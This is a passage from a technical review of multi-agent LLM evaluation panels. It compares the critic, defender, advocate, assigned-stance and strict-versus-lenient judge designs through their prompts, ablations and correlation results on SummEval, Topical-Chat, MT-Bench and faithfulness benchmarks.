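This is a cleaner ablation than ChatEval's. Making the Critic neutral lowers performance by 0.08 to 0.12. The neutral panel also does worse than the single judge in three of the four comparisons, although Kim and colleagues describe it as at least on par. Any gain over a single judge therefore comes from instructing the Critic to attack, since three agents and a loop are not enough on their own.

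It is less clear why the order helps. With GPT-4, it raises the correlation by 0.132 for fluency and 0.124 for coherence, but by only 0.015 for consistency, the dimension on which a critic could check its objections against the article. With GPT-3.5, consistency gains 0.162, more than any other dimension.

Kim and colleagues also tried two prompts between neutral and fully hostile, and found that a more critical Critic gave better results. But the instructions for the "moderately negative" Critic included "Assess leniently the scores", so the prompts do not become more critical as steadily as their labels suggest. A longer devil's advocate prompt scored 0.601 on SummEval, compared with 0.597 for the shorter one, which suggests that the exact wording matters little. Performance leveled off at four rounds and fell slightly at five. The best variant added a fourth agent, a Tie-Breaker that reads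 the whole debate and sets the score if the Scorer and the Critic cannot agree.

These historical results come from single runs of November 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without margins of error. The size of DEBATE's lead also depends on which ChatEval score is used. Chan and colleagues had reported 0.684 on Topical-Chat, not 0.653, which would cut the lead from 0.076 to 0.045.

### CourtEval: a defense for the first score

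*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) adds a Defender to answer the Critic. The Grader acts as the judge, the Critic as the prosecutor and the Defender as the defense attorney, while a Controller starts the debate and relays the messages. The Grader must read the instructions and the text carefully and assess the text "in a logical manner". The Critic's instructions closely follow DEBATE's. The Defender must check whether the Critic's feedback is accurate and try to "criticize feedback as much as possible."

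The Grader gives a first score with reasons, the Critic challenges it, and the Defender replies to the Critic's objections. The Grader then considers both arguments and keeps or changes its score. This cycle repeats until the Critic or the Defender calls a stop, and the Grader's last score is the result. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the Defender receives the score but not the Critic's objections, so it can't reply to them, and the debate stops early only if both the Critic and the Defender find no issue.

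The courtroom comparison is misleading because CourtEval's Critic challenges the Grader's score, whereas a prosecutor attacks the defendant, which here would be the text. If the score is too low, a good Critic argues for the text and the Defender has to argue against the text. Yu describes the Defender as supporting the text, which is true only when the Critic wants a lower score.

Both examples that Kumar and colleagues print show this situation. In each, people gave a summary 2 for coherence and the Grader first gave it 3. In the first example, the Critic proposes 1, the Defender proposes 2, and the Grader changes its score to 2. In the second, the Critic proposes 2, the Defender proposes keeping the 3, and the Grader again changes its score to 2. The Grader ends on the human score both times and doesn't simply follow the last speaker, though two selected cases are not much evidence.

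In Kumar and colleagues' GPT-4o results, CourtEval has an average Spearman correlation of 0.621 on SummEval, compared with 0.592 for DEBATE, 0.524 for ChatEval and 0.517 for G-Eval. On Topical-Chat, the correlations are 0.736, 0.685, 0.652 and 0.622, in the same order. They did not test CourtEval without the Critic or without the Defender, so the comparison with DEBATE is the closest available substitute for an ablation of the Defender.

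That comparison has a serious problem because its scores differ by constant ratios or margins, while separate runs with different models should differ by irregular amounts. Kumar and colleagues state that they reproduced the DEBATE results, and they list GPT-4o as the model. But all ten of CourtEval's SummEval correlations with GPT-4o (Spearman and Kendall, for four dimensions and the average) are 1.04 times the GPT-4 results that Kim and colleagues published for DEBATE, to three decimal places. For instance, 0.610 becomes 0.634 and 0.643 becomes 0.669. The ten reproduced DEBATE figures are 0.992 times the same published results. On Topical-Chat with Gemini, CourtEval's lead over DEBATE is exactly 0.010 for both correlations on all four dimensions. The published tables do not show how the pattern arose, but until someone explains it, they are not good evidence that a Defender helps.

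CourtEval is also slow and expensive. Kumar and colleagues estimate that each round takes three times as long as a single judge, so the four rounds after which scores stopped improving take twelve times as long. They put the cost at $0.0377 per score, or about $240 to score SummEval's 1,600 summaries on all four dimensions. These figures assume a GPT-4o price that is half the one they quote elsewhere in the paper.

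### D3: advocates, a judge and a jury

D3 compares two answers to a question instead of scoring one text. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models Through Iterative Debates* (Bandi, Bandi and Harrasse, 2024) introduced two versions of the design. In MORE, three advocates for each answer argue once, and a judge scores the two sides. In SAMRE, each answer has one advocate. The advocates argue for up to four rounds, the judge gives scores and advice after each round, and a jury votes at the end.

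An advocate has a stance as well as a job, because its prompt fixes which answer it must prefer. It is to be a "fierce advocate" and to use rhetoric and persuasion, respectfully, in at most 100 words. It sees both answers, the opponent's last argument and the judge's latest feedback. The judge sees the question, the answers, the two arguments and its own previous scores. It awards each side 1 to 20 points on each of six criteria:

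- relevance to the question
- accuracy and use of credible sources
- depth and completeness
- clarity and logical flow
- strength of reasoning and factual support
- effectiveness in addressing the opponent's points

The debate stops early if the judge favors the same answer in two consecutive rounds.

The jurors are the only agents with personas. They include an entrepreneur who knows AI, a social worker concerned with local communities, the middle-aged owner of a business, a young campaigner for the environment and an ethics professor who has retired. The pseudocode has only three jurors. The jurors decide by majority vote after reading the record of the debate, which includes the judge's scores, so their votes are not independent of the judge. Nothing in their backgrounds is specific to the questions they decide.

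On human preferences from MT-Bench, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.84 as a single judge, 0.87 with MORE and 0.89 with SAMRE. When Bandi and colleagues removed the jury and let the judge's average scores decide, accuracy rose to 0.91. It rose by 0.01 or 0.02 for each of the six models they tested. The jury, the part of the system with the most role-play, thus made the results slightly worse. The cause could be the jurors' personas or the extra vote, and the 2024 experiment does not separate the two.

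Bandi and colleagues credit the improvement over the single judge to the advocates and the repeated rounds, but their prompt put the single judge at a disadvantage. It describes the task as "scoring a debate" and asks for points for addressing the opponent's arguments, although the judge was given only two answers and no debate. The prompt also includes the advice "Don't overthink!"

The accuracies are also surprisingly high. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons when neither called a tie. If each voter picks the more popular answer with probability q, two voters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and setting this to 0.81 gives q ≈ 0.89. Even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match a single voter only 89% of the time, and less often if q varied between pairs. GPT-4-turbo reached 92% without the jury, so the reference labels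 must combine several votes, or the pairs must have been easier than those of Zheng and colleagues.

The 2024 paper includes a proof that several advocates widen the gap between the two answers' scores. The proof assumes that the extra advocates help the higher-scoring answer more than the other, which is most of the conclusion. In a second model, almost every round widens the gap, so even two equally good answers would end up far apart in score. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026), the conference version that gave the system its name, replaces the second model with one in which the gap approaches the true difference. It also adds two more datasets and a limit on the number of tokens a debate may use.

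### What designers still write for each task

Functional roles such as "scorer" or "critic" apply to any text, so they should need less rewriting between tasks than characters do. The published prompts only partly support this.

| System | Can stay the same | Written for the task |
|---|---|---|
| DEBATE | Commander, Scorer and Critic instructions; stopping rule | Task description, definition of each dimension, scale, evaluation steps; Tie-Breaker prompt |
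| CourtEval | Controller, Grader and Critic instructions | Task description, definition of each dimension, scale; part of the Defender prompt |
| D3 | Advocate instructions; order of the debate | Judge's six criteria and scale; list of jurors |

DEBATE's prompt for coherence defines the term for summaries, with a reminder that a summary should not be "a heap of related information". It then gives three steps: find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear order, and choose a score from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues based these prompts on G-Eval's. The two benchmarks they used have eight dimensions between them, and each dimension needs its own definition.

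Even functional roles contain some task-specific wording. CourtEval's Defender is told to "Read the paper and its summary", although the benchmarks consist of news summaries and chat replies. The phrase seems to be left over from another task, like the news personas in ChatEval. DEBATE's Tie-Breaker prompt mentions a news article and would need editing for dialogue. D3's criteria suit answers to questions in general, but they include credible sources, which matter little in a short story. Functional roles save designers from inventing characters, but designers still have to define a good text, as they would for a single judge.

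### The critic that must object

Almost every text has some fault, and a devil's advocate told to criticize will find it. If the scoring agent can't distinguish serious faults from trivial ones, good texts will lose points. The correlations reported for DEBATE and CourtEval can't rule this out, because they would be the same if the Critic took one point off every summary.

As safeguards, DEBATE lets the Critic declare "NO ISSUE" and gives the Scorer the last word. Kim and colleagues published the distribution of scores, which allows a rough check. On SummEval, DEBATE's average score is within about 0.13 points of the human average on every dimension, so the panel is not harsh overall. But it gives the lowest fluency score, 1, to 7.7% of summaries (about 123 of the 1,600), while people gave it to 0.6% (about 10). It also gives more 5s for fluency than people do. There are no such figures for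 the Scorer alone, so it is unclear whether the Critic is responsible for the extra 1s.

CourtEval uses a Defender to expose exaggerated criticism, but the Defender doesn't always succeed. Kumar and colleagues found that their panel still gave fluency scores of 2 or 3 to summaries with small capitalization and punctuation errors, where people gave 4 or 5. These low scores resemble the first score in the Merson debate. The panel also marked summaries down for abrupt transitions and for informal phrases that are normal in sports reporting. It gave one summary, about the footballer Jordan Henderson's new contract, 2 for coherence, while people gave it 4.

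In D3, both answers face an opponent, so criticism that hurts them equally does not change the winner. But the judge scores the arguments as well as reading the answers, so a weak answer could win if its advocate is more persuasive than the other.

Critics that are free to agree may instead miss real flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies answers that are either right or wrong, using critics that could agree or disagree. With every pair of models, the critics missed flaws more often than they fabricated objections. This gives some support to pushing a critic to be tougher, provided that the judge checks the objections. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) takes up the separate question of whether a strict agent lowers a panel's scores for subjective qualities.

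Some newer designs build in such a check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which deals with software, an Examiner first lists the facts without judging quality. An Advocate then argues for the highest score those facts allow, a Challenger argues the opposite case, and the judge must verify the Challenger's findings against the list. For essays, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) has a separate agent rate the arguments of an Advocate and a Skeptic and flag invented evidence. These checks work best when the text can confirm or refute an objection, such as a claim that a program leaves an error unhandled, and help less when the Critic complains that a summary reads awkwardly.

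## MADISSE: agents assigned opposite verdicts

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADISSE, short for Multi-Agent Debate with Initial Stance for Summary Evaluation. The method judges whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it. Each agent is told which verdict it has already reached. This resembles D3, where each advocate has to prefer one of two answers, but MADISSE's agents debate a single text.

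The design responds to a weakness of single judges: fluent prose often leads them to miss errors. Some newer models still have this problem. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labeled 2,044 sentences, mostly from machine-written summaries of news and similar texts, and asked several models to find the unfaithful ones. Excluding unclear cases, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21.3% of the unfaithful sentences. Its balanced accuracy of 60.4% implies that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the faithful ones, so it accepted sentences too readily. GPT-5 caught 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences and wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful ones.

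### From assigned belief to verdict

The program tells half of the agents that they believe the summary is faithful and the other half that they believe it is unfaithful, regardless of the truth or what the model would have concluded on its own. Each agent must then find a reason for its assigned belief.

The agents debate for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agree. They read one another's arguments in shuffled order so that neither side consistently benefits from coming first. They may change their verdicts during the debate. With four agents, two start on each side, so agreement requires both members of one side to change their verdicts. Separate agents called adjudicators weigh the arguments and deliver a verdict. The session can also run several times in parallel, with the results combined.

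The opening verdicts contain no information about the summary. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, give a convenient way to express this. In their model, a message m shifts a judge's log-odds by

log [ p(m | Y = 1) / p(m | Y = 0) ],

where Y is the true label and both probabilities also depend on what the judge already knows. In MADISSE, two of the four agents open with "unfaithful" whether or not the summary contains an error. The two probabilities are therefore equal, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. An adjudicator can learn only from the reasons the agents give and from who changes sides. If the agents assigned to "unfaithful" can point to a date that contradicts the source, that is evidence. If they can only complain that the summary is vague, it is probably faithful.

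### What the stances add

Koupaee and colleagues tested the system with four agents running on Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. On MeetingBank, a collection of city council meetings, debate without assigned stances reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, about the same as sampling the model repeatedly without debate. Debate with assigned stances reached 75.1%, and running three sessions in parallel brought it to 78.1%.

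The increase from 69.1% to 75.1% is the most informative, because both panels debate but only one has assigned stances. The result for the panel without stances also fits ChatEval's ablation, in which agents with identical roles did no better than a single judge.

In an ordinary debate, an error may go unmentioned because every agent misses it. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of error 80% of the time. If four copies made their mistakes independently, all four would miss the error in 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of cases. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would lie between 41% and 80%. In MADISSE, two agents always have to look for an error. Koupaee and colleagues attribute the gain to this even split of stances, which they believe produces more meaningful debates and exposes more errors.

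Two agents have to look for an error even when there is none, which risks false alarms, meaning faithful summaries that the panel calls unfaithful. Assigned stances did increase false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful ones accepted, so a gain of 6 points means that the two shares rose by a total of 12. If the false alarm rate rises by 5 points, for example, the share of unfaithful summaries caught must rise by 17.

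The value of that trade-off depends on how common errors are. Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful. Among 1,000 such sentences, a 17-point rise in the share of errors caught would add about 10 correct warnings, while a 5-point rise in the false-alarm rate would add about 47 wrong ones. For Qwen3 8B, with 32% of its sentences unfaithful, the same changes would add about 54 correct warnings and 34 wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is the same in both cases. A panel like this is therefore more useful for checking a weak summarizer, or for choosing which sentences a person should check, than for automatically rejecting a strong summarizer's work.

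The advantage also varied across datasets. On CNN news summaries, one of three other datasets in the study, MADISSE's Krippendorff's alpha did not exceed the best baseline's. Part of the 3-point gain from parallel sessions may be the ordinary benefit of combining several noisy verdicts. The sessions also require a lot of computation, since four agents speaking in three rounds of three sessions produce up to 36 debate messages about one summary, before any adjudication.

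### Stances that agents may drop

MADISSE's agents start from an assigned verdict but don't have to defend it to the end. This freedom may matter a great deal, because debates in which agents must win have been bad at finding errors.

Chen and colleagues tested such a competitive debate on RealMistake, a set of model responses to be judged as containing a mistake or not. Two debaters argued for opposite answers and a judge decided between them. Chen and colleagues measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake) with recall (the share of mistakes caught) and gives recall more weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 on its own. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B and also served as the judge, the score fell to 56.4, mainly because more mistakes went undetected. Chen and colleagues found invented evidence and overconfident claims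 in the transcripts.

However, the result evidently depends on which model judges the debate as well as on the opposing positions. When the two models swapped roles, so that Llama 3.1 70B was the first debater and the judge, the same competitive procedure scored 80.2, only slightly below the best single model. Over ten repeated runs the two arrangements averaged 62.1 and 71.0, a smaller difference than in the first result but still a large one.

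A collaborative version did better. Its debaters concede correct points, add evidence the other has missed and support their claims with quotations that a program checks against the text. They debate only if their first answers differ. This version scored 86.3 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and over ten runs it scored 83.5, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found collaborative debate better than adversarial debate, though for solving problems rather than grading.

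MADISSE falls between these designs because it forces a disagreement at the start, as competitive debate does, but then lets the agents seek agreement. Chen and colleagues found that debaters who sought a consensus settled their disagreements largely without regard to which of them was right, and that a strong model often abandoned a correct answer when paired with a weaker one. MADISSE's four agents all ran on the same model, so none was weaker than the others, but stopping the debate early when they agree still means taking agreement as a sign that the question is settled.

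Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CSMAD*, object to preset stances in general because an agent that must defend a false verdict can introduce misleading arguments. Their evidence is mixed. They compared several methods of checking claims on two public datasets, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Qwen3 8B. Adversarial debate scored lower than collaborative debate in three of the four comparisons, and the largest gap was 5 points, with Qwen3 8B. But CFMAD, which also uses preset stances, beat collaborative debate in three of the four, and they call it the strongest baseline.

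Their own method sets up opposing claims without assigning any agent a stance. For the claim "Chairs with cotton seats are durable," a model writes a contradictory claim, that such chairs wear out fast. One agent judges the original and the other judges the contradiction, and each can answer true or false. Exactly one of the claims should be true, so the agents exchange reasons only if they judge both true or both false. This method scored highest in all four comparisons. It depends on the second claim contradicting the first, which 78.0% of the model's freely worded attempts did. Adding a separate check, and using a plain negation when an attempt failed it, raised the figure to 95.6%.

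The results from Chen and colleagues and from Gupta and colleagues are a reason to let agents abandon an assigned stance, and perhaps to avoid small models. But neither group tested MADISSE, so the results don't show that its opening stances do harm.

### Sentences that can be read both ways

Sometimes neither side concedes because a reader could fairly call the summary sentence either faithful or unfaithful. Koupaee and colleagues classified 131 of the 770 summary sentences they examined (17%) as ambiguous in this way and drew up a detailed taxonomy of the causes.

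Ding and colleagues give a clear example of one cause. In their source text, plans for a chemical plant in Xiamen provoked a backlash in 2007, which led the local government to move the plant. In the summary, the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007." The source supports this sentence if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move. An agent assigned "faithful" can defend the first reading, and an agent assigned "unfaithful" can defend the second. Neither agent is mistaken, and another round of debate would not resolve their disagreement.

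Koupaee and colleagues used the arguments from the debates to detect such cases. This scored 71.4%, compared with 52.0% for a method that looked for variation between repeated samples from the model. Sampling may do worse because the model notices only one reading. If it always connects "in 2007" with the protests, it will answer "faithful" every time, and the samples won't vary. Assigning stances makes half of the agents look for the other reading. Since this procedure always produces two opposing arguments, the sentence is ambiguous only if both are sound.

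The share of ambiguous sentences depends heavily on the definition. Ding and colleagues classified fewer than 1% of their sentences as having multiple interpretations and another 9% as true but requiring outside knowledge to verify. For example, one summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, while the source mentions only that he won the green jacket six times. Readers will disagree about whether this summary is faithful, depending on whether they accept the outside knowledge that the Masters champion receives a green jacket. Even GPT-5 recognized few of the sentences in either class, although its balanced accuracy on the clear cases was 82.5%.

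Ambiguity also makes it harder to measure a judge's accuracy. If 17% of sentences have two defensible labels and the dataset records one of them roughly at random, a judge that makes no real mistakes will still differ from the labels on about 8.5% of all sentences. Some of MADISSE's false alarms may be fair readings that the annotators didn't choose. Consistent with this, Koupaee and colleagues report that the panel performed even better on the unambiguous summaries alone.

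### Questions with two known answers

The instruction "you believe this summary is unfaithful" applies equally to summaries of news, meetings and interviews, so designers who assign stances don't have to choose a character, such as a journalist or a psychologist, for each kind of text. They still have to define faithfulness, including how much outside knowledge a summary may use.

To assign opposite verdicts, the designer must know every possible answer before the debate starts, and there should be only two. Faithfulness evaluation meets these conditions if ambiguous cases are set aside. So do questions such as whether a response contains a mistake, or which of two answers is better if ties are not allowed.

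When there are more than two possible answers, assigning two debaters opposite sides can leave some answers with no one to argue for them. The system in *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks claims against evidence from the web and has four possible verdicts: "supported," "refuted," "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence." A moderator gives the verdict, but one debater must support the claim and the other must refute it, so neither argues for the last two verdicts.

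The moderator can still reach the correct verdict. For example, one claim in the study was that the premier of the Australian state of Victoria had sold water rights to China. Both debaters relied on speculation, and the moderator correctly chose "not enough evidence." But hearing a case for each side pushed the moderator toward neutral verdicts even when the evidence supported or refuted the claim. With Llama 3.1 8B as the moderator, the rate of false "conflicting evidence" verdicts was 26.2%, compared with 12.6% when the same model judged alone. For "not enough evidence," the rates were 9.4% and 4.5%.

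Overall accuracy still rose from 45.6% to 53.4%, but the debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the moderator, which could account for the gain. With GPT-4o as the moderator, the debate scored 57.4%, while two GPT-4o agents that cooperated instead of taking opposing stances scored 57.0%. He and colleagues largely removed the bias toward neutral verdicts by training the Llama moderator on debates about claims with known labels. This lowered the two false-verdict rates to 1.5% and 2.0%, but the training requires labeled examples of the task, unlike a panel built only from prompts.

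Assigning opposite verdicts works even less well for ratings on a scale. If people score a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, a designer could tell one agent that the score is 2 and another that it is 4, but the right answer may be 5. Splitting the scale into yes-or-no questions (is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on) would require four debates for every dimension of every text. Written feedback has no fixed set of answers to assign. Assigned verdicts are therefore unsuitable for most of what SummEval and Topical-Chat measure, including fluency, coherence and engagingness. A designer can still tell agents to be strict or lenient, which influences the score without specifying it.

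## A strict judge and a lenient judge: a controlled test of assigned roles

In *Beyond Consensus*, Minsoo Song and colleagues paired a strict judge with a lenient one and found that their joint scores matched human ratings less closely than a single judge's. They also tested discussion without the roles and the strict role without discussion. The ChatEval experiments had separated roles from discussion in a similar way, but on only 80 questions.

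### Five conditions and two tasks

Song and colleagues compared five ways of using the same model:

1. A single judge scores the text once.
2. A strict judge scores it once, alone.
3. Two neutral judges discuss it.
4. A strict judge and a lenient judge discuss it.
5. The strict and lenient judges discuss it without seeing each other's scores.

In each discussion, the two agents first score the text separately. In four further rounds, each agent reads the other's latest assessment and then keeps or revises its own scores. The result is the average of the two agents' last scores, so the agents don't have to agree. This takes ten model calls per text, compared with one for the single judge. An appendix adds a sixth condition, a lenient judge alone.

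The texts were 600 Korean essays on six topics and 700 English summaries from SummEval. The judges used a 1-to-5 scale to score each essay on content, organization and expression, and each summary on SummEval's usual four dimensions. The six models were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion). These are small or mid-sized models, and Song and colleagues suppressed the reasoning that some of them can produce before answering, so the results may not hold for large reasoning models.

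### How the prompts define strict and lenient

The strict essay judge must assume that the essay has flaws. It can score a dimension above 3 only if it finds specific evidence of quality, and it should consider a 1 or 2 for a major flaw. The lenient judge must recognize the essay's potential, give at least 3 unless a flaw is obvious, and consider a 4 if the weaknesses are only partial. For summaries, the strict prompt reads "Default assumption: the summary has flaws. Prove otherwise." The lenient prompt reads "Give benefit of the doubt when possible."

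Human raters gave the essays an average score of 3.486 and the summaries 4.285. Because both averages are above 3, the strict judge's ceiling of 3 lowers the score of an average text, while the lenient judge's floor of 3 leaves it unchanged.

Milder wording has a much smaller effect. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four open models score AI-written treatment recommendations for diabetes from 0 to 100. Their strict and lenient prompts differed in how much detail a recommendation needed for full marks. The strict prompt lowered scores by 2.15 points, about 2% of the scale, while the choice of judge model changed them by up to 13 points. In Song and colleagues' study, the strict and lenient judges' separate essay scores differed by 0.84 points, or 21% of the range from 1 to 5. The tasks are very different,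 but the size of a strictness effect evidently depends on the instructions in the prompt.

### Scores and rankings

The table shows averages over the six models. The lenient judge's mean scores come from adding its reported shifts to the human means.

| Condition | Essays: mean | Essays: RMSE | Essays: ρ | Summaries: mean | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.486 | – | – | 4.285 | – | – |
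| Single judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges, discussion | 3.249 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.964 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient, discussion | 2.900 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.831 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 2.767 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.667 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

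The strict-lenient panel does worse than the single judge on every measure. Song and colleagues checked the difference with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the texts 10,000 times and recomputes the difference each time. The difference was significant on both tasks (p < 0.0001), but not for every model. Gemma 3 27B scored essays about as accurately either way (p = 0.85), and Gemma 3 4B showed no clear difference on essays (p = 0.69) or summaries (p = 0.46). The tests treat the six models as fixed, so they support generalizing the result to similar texts but not to other models.

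The lenient judge, used alone, has the lowest RMSE on both tasks, even though it ranks the texts less accurately than the single judge. Song and colleagues suggest this may be an artifact of the high human ratings. A judge that gives high scores will be close to those ratings whether or not it can tell a good text from a mediocre one.

### Why the panel ends up close to the strict judge

If the two roles had equal influence, the panel's average would lie midway between the scores that the strict and lenient judges give alone. On essays, the strict judge is 0.754 below the human mean and the lenient judge 0.086 above it, so the midpoint is

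(−0.754 + 0.086) / 2 = −0.334.

The panel's actual shift was −0.589. On summaries, the midpoint was −0.335 and the panel's shift −0.454. Another way to express this is to ask what weight w on the strict judge's mean would reproduce the panel's mean:

w = (3.572 − 2.900) / (3.572 − 2.733) ≈ 0.80.

For summaries, the weight is about 0.71. Song and colleagues call this strict-stance dominance and treat it as their central finding.

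The round-by-round averages on essays show the pull in some models but not all. GPT-4o-mini's panel average fell from 3.08 to 2.45, Qwen3.5 27B's from 2.76 to 2.32, and Gemma 3 12B's from 3.06 to 2.79. Gemma 3 27B's stayed between 3.50 and 3.57. Gemma 3 4B's rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and its two judges remained more than half a point apart throughout. Qwen3.5 9B's judges started a point apart and almost agreed after one exchange, but their scores were well below the human scores.

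Song and colleagues argue that the lenient prompt is much weaker, with about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect. But they measure both effects from the human mean, and the single judge scores below that mean. Measured from the single judge, the lenient role raises essay scores by 0.227 and the strict role lowers them by 0.612. On summaries, the lenient role has the larger effect, raising scores by 0.293 while the strict role lowers them by 0.263. A weak lenient prompt therefore can't explain why the strict judge also prevails on summaries.

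The prompts for the later rounds may partly explain this. On essays, the strict judge is told that it "may raise" scores it set too low, but the lenient judge is ordered to lower scores it gave without evidence. On summaries, each judge is ordered to correct its own excesses. The panel ended 0.255 below the midpoint on essays and 0.119 below it on summaries, which fits this difference in wording, although the tasks differ in other ways too. Faults may also be easier to prove than merits. Both judges should accept only points they can verify in the text. This may favor the strict judge, who can quote a spelling mistake, because no single quotation can show that an essay has none.

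This constant downward pull distinguishes the strict judge from a devil's advocate, which may also argue for a higher score.

### Roles change the level, but discussion can damage the ranking

Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of human alignment comes mainly from the roles rather than the interaction. Their table supports this for score levels. On essays, neutral discussion adds 0.089 to the single judge's RMSE, while discussion between the strict and lenient judges adds 0.291.

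The results differ for essay rankings. The strict role alone lowers the Spearman correlation only from 0.504 to 0.499, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Neutral discussion lowers it to 0.451, and adding the roles lowers it further to 0.424, so about two-thirds of the panel's loss appears without any strict or lenient role. On summaries, neutral discussion accounts for only 0.011 of a total loss of 0.049.

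The effects differed widely between models. On essays, almost all of the average drop in correlation from neutral discussion came from Gemma 3 12B, which fell from 0.554 to 0.397, and Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 0.409 to 0.274. The other four models lost less than 0.01 on average. Both Gemma models ranked essays slightly better with strict and lenient roles than with neutral ones. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.516 as a single judge and fell only slightly with the strict role alone (0.477) or neutral discussion (0.493), but it fell to 0.315 when strict and lenient judges discussed. On summaries, both Qwen models ranked slightly better with the strict-lenient panel than alone.

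The neutral condition also has two weaknesses as a test of discussion. The first is that two agents with the same model and prompt, run at temperature 0, have little new to exchange, as with ChatEval's identical roles. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) avoided this by running copies of a model at different temperatures, or by combining different models, without giving them opposing roles. The agents judged whether answers were right or wrong, and in every setup tested, debate was less accurate than the panel's best member alone. The smallest loss was 0.7 percentage points, and the best panel of different models lost 3.3. This suggests that discussion can reduce accuracy even when the agents differ and none has a strict role.

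The other weakness is that the neutral prompt differs from the single judge's. For summaries, the single-judge prompt describes a "strict and consistent evaluator". Song and colleagues reason that the word "strict" would handicap the single judge, so its lead over the strict-lenient panel is, if anything, understated. That is reasonable, but the same handicap would make neutral discussion look better than it is. The single judge and the neutral panel had almost the same RMSE on summaries (p = 0.32), so a single judge without "strict" in its prompt might have beaten the panel. Running a single judge on the neutral prompt would have settled this.

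The distinction between level and ranking matters because level errors are easier to fix. Squared RMSE is the sum of two parts:

RMSE² = (average error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)².

For the Qwen3.5 27B panel on essays, the average error was 2.32 − 3.49 = −1.17 and the RMSE was 1.281. This constant shift accounts for about 1.37 of the 1.64 mean squared error. Adding 1.17 to every score would reduce the RMSE to about 0.52 without changing the ranking.

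*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this kind of correction on 977 Brazilian essays scored out of 1,000. The twelve models, which had no strict or lenient roles, differed by up to 219 points in their average scores, but their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correcting each model by its average error on 30 human-scored essays reduced the mean RMSE from 191 to 162 points, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. The correction removed each model's constant offset but not its disagreements with the human scores on particular essays. A designer with a few human-scored examples could use the same method to correct much of the error in a strict panel's average score, but not to recover the ranking accuracy it had lost.

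Some of the level error on the Korean essays may come from a mismatch between scales rather than from severity. The human raters marked content out of 25 and the other two dimensions out of 10, and Song and colleagues converted the marks proportionally to a five-point scale. The human mean of 3.486 therefore represents about 70% of the marks. The judges instead followed verbal definitions in which 3 means average, and an average essay does not necessarily earn 60% of the marks, the equivalent of a 3 on the converted scale.

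### Hidden scores and swapped models

Song and colleagues considered a rival explanation for the damage, anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimates toward it. If so, hiding the scores should have helped, but it made the average results worse on both tasks. The gap between the judges' final scores more than doubled, from 0.176 to 0.385 on essays and from 0.076 to 0.224 on summaries, and the mean scores fell almost to those of the strict judge alone. Song and colleagues infer that seeing the scores helps the agents coordinate.

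In the hidden-score condition, however, the program replaced every number in the written reasons with a placeholder, not just the scores. An objection that a summary gave the wrong date would have lost the date. This could have hurt the discussion of summaries even if anchoring played some part. The effect also varied by model. Hiding the scores slightly lowered the essay RMSE for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 27B, while Gemma 3 12B's Spearman correlation dropped to 0.173, the lowest in the study.

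Giving the two roles to different models did not solve the problem either. With Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5 9B as the lenient one, the essay RMSE was 0.746. Swapping the roles raised it to 1.143, slightly worse than the 1.055 Qwen3.5 9B scored alone as a strict judge. All four mixed panels had a higher RMSE than Gemma 3 27B alone, which scored 0.528 on essays and 0.414 on summaries. The test included no mixed panels with neutral roles, so part of the increase in error could come from pairing a good judge with a weaker one.

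### What defenders of personas can reply

The strongest reason to doubt that the shift in score level carries over to ChatEval is that its personas, such as General Public and Critic, direct an agent's attention without setting a default score. Song and colleagues tested one pair of roles in a procedure of their own design, and acknowledge that other roles or ways of combining scores might give different results. ChatEval's main experiment also compares two answers, so equal strictness toward both would not change the winner.

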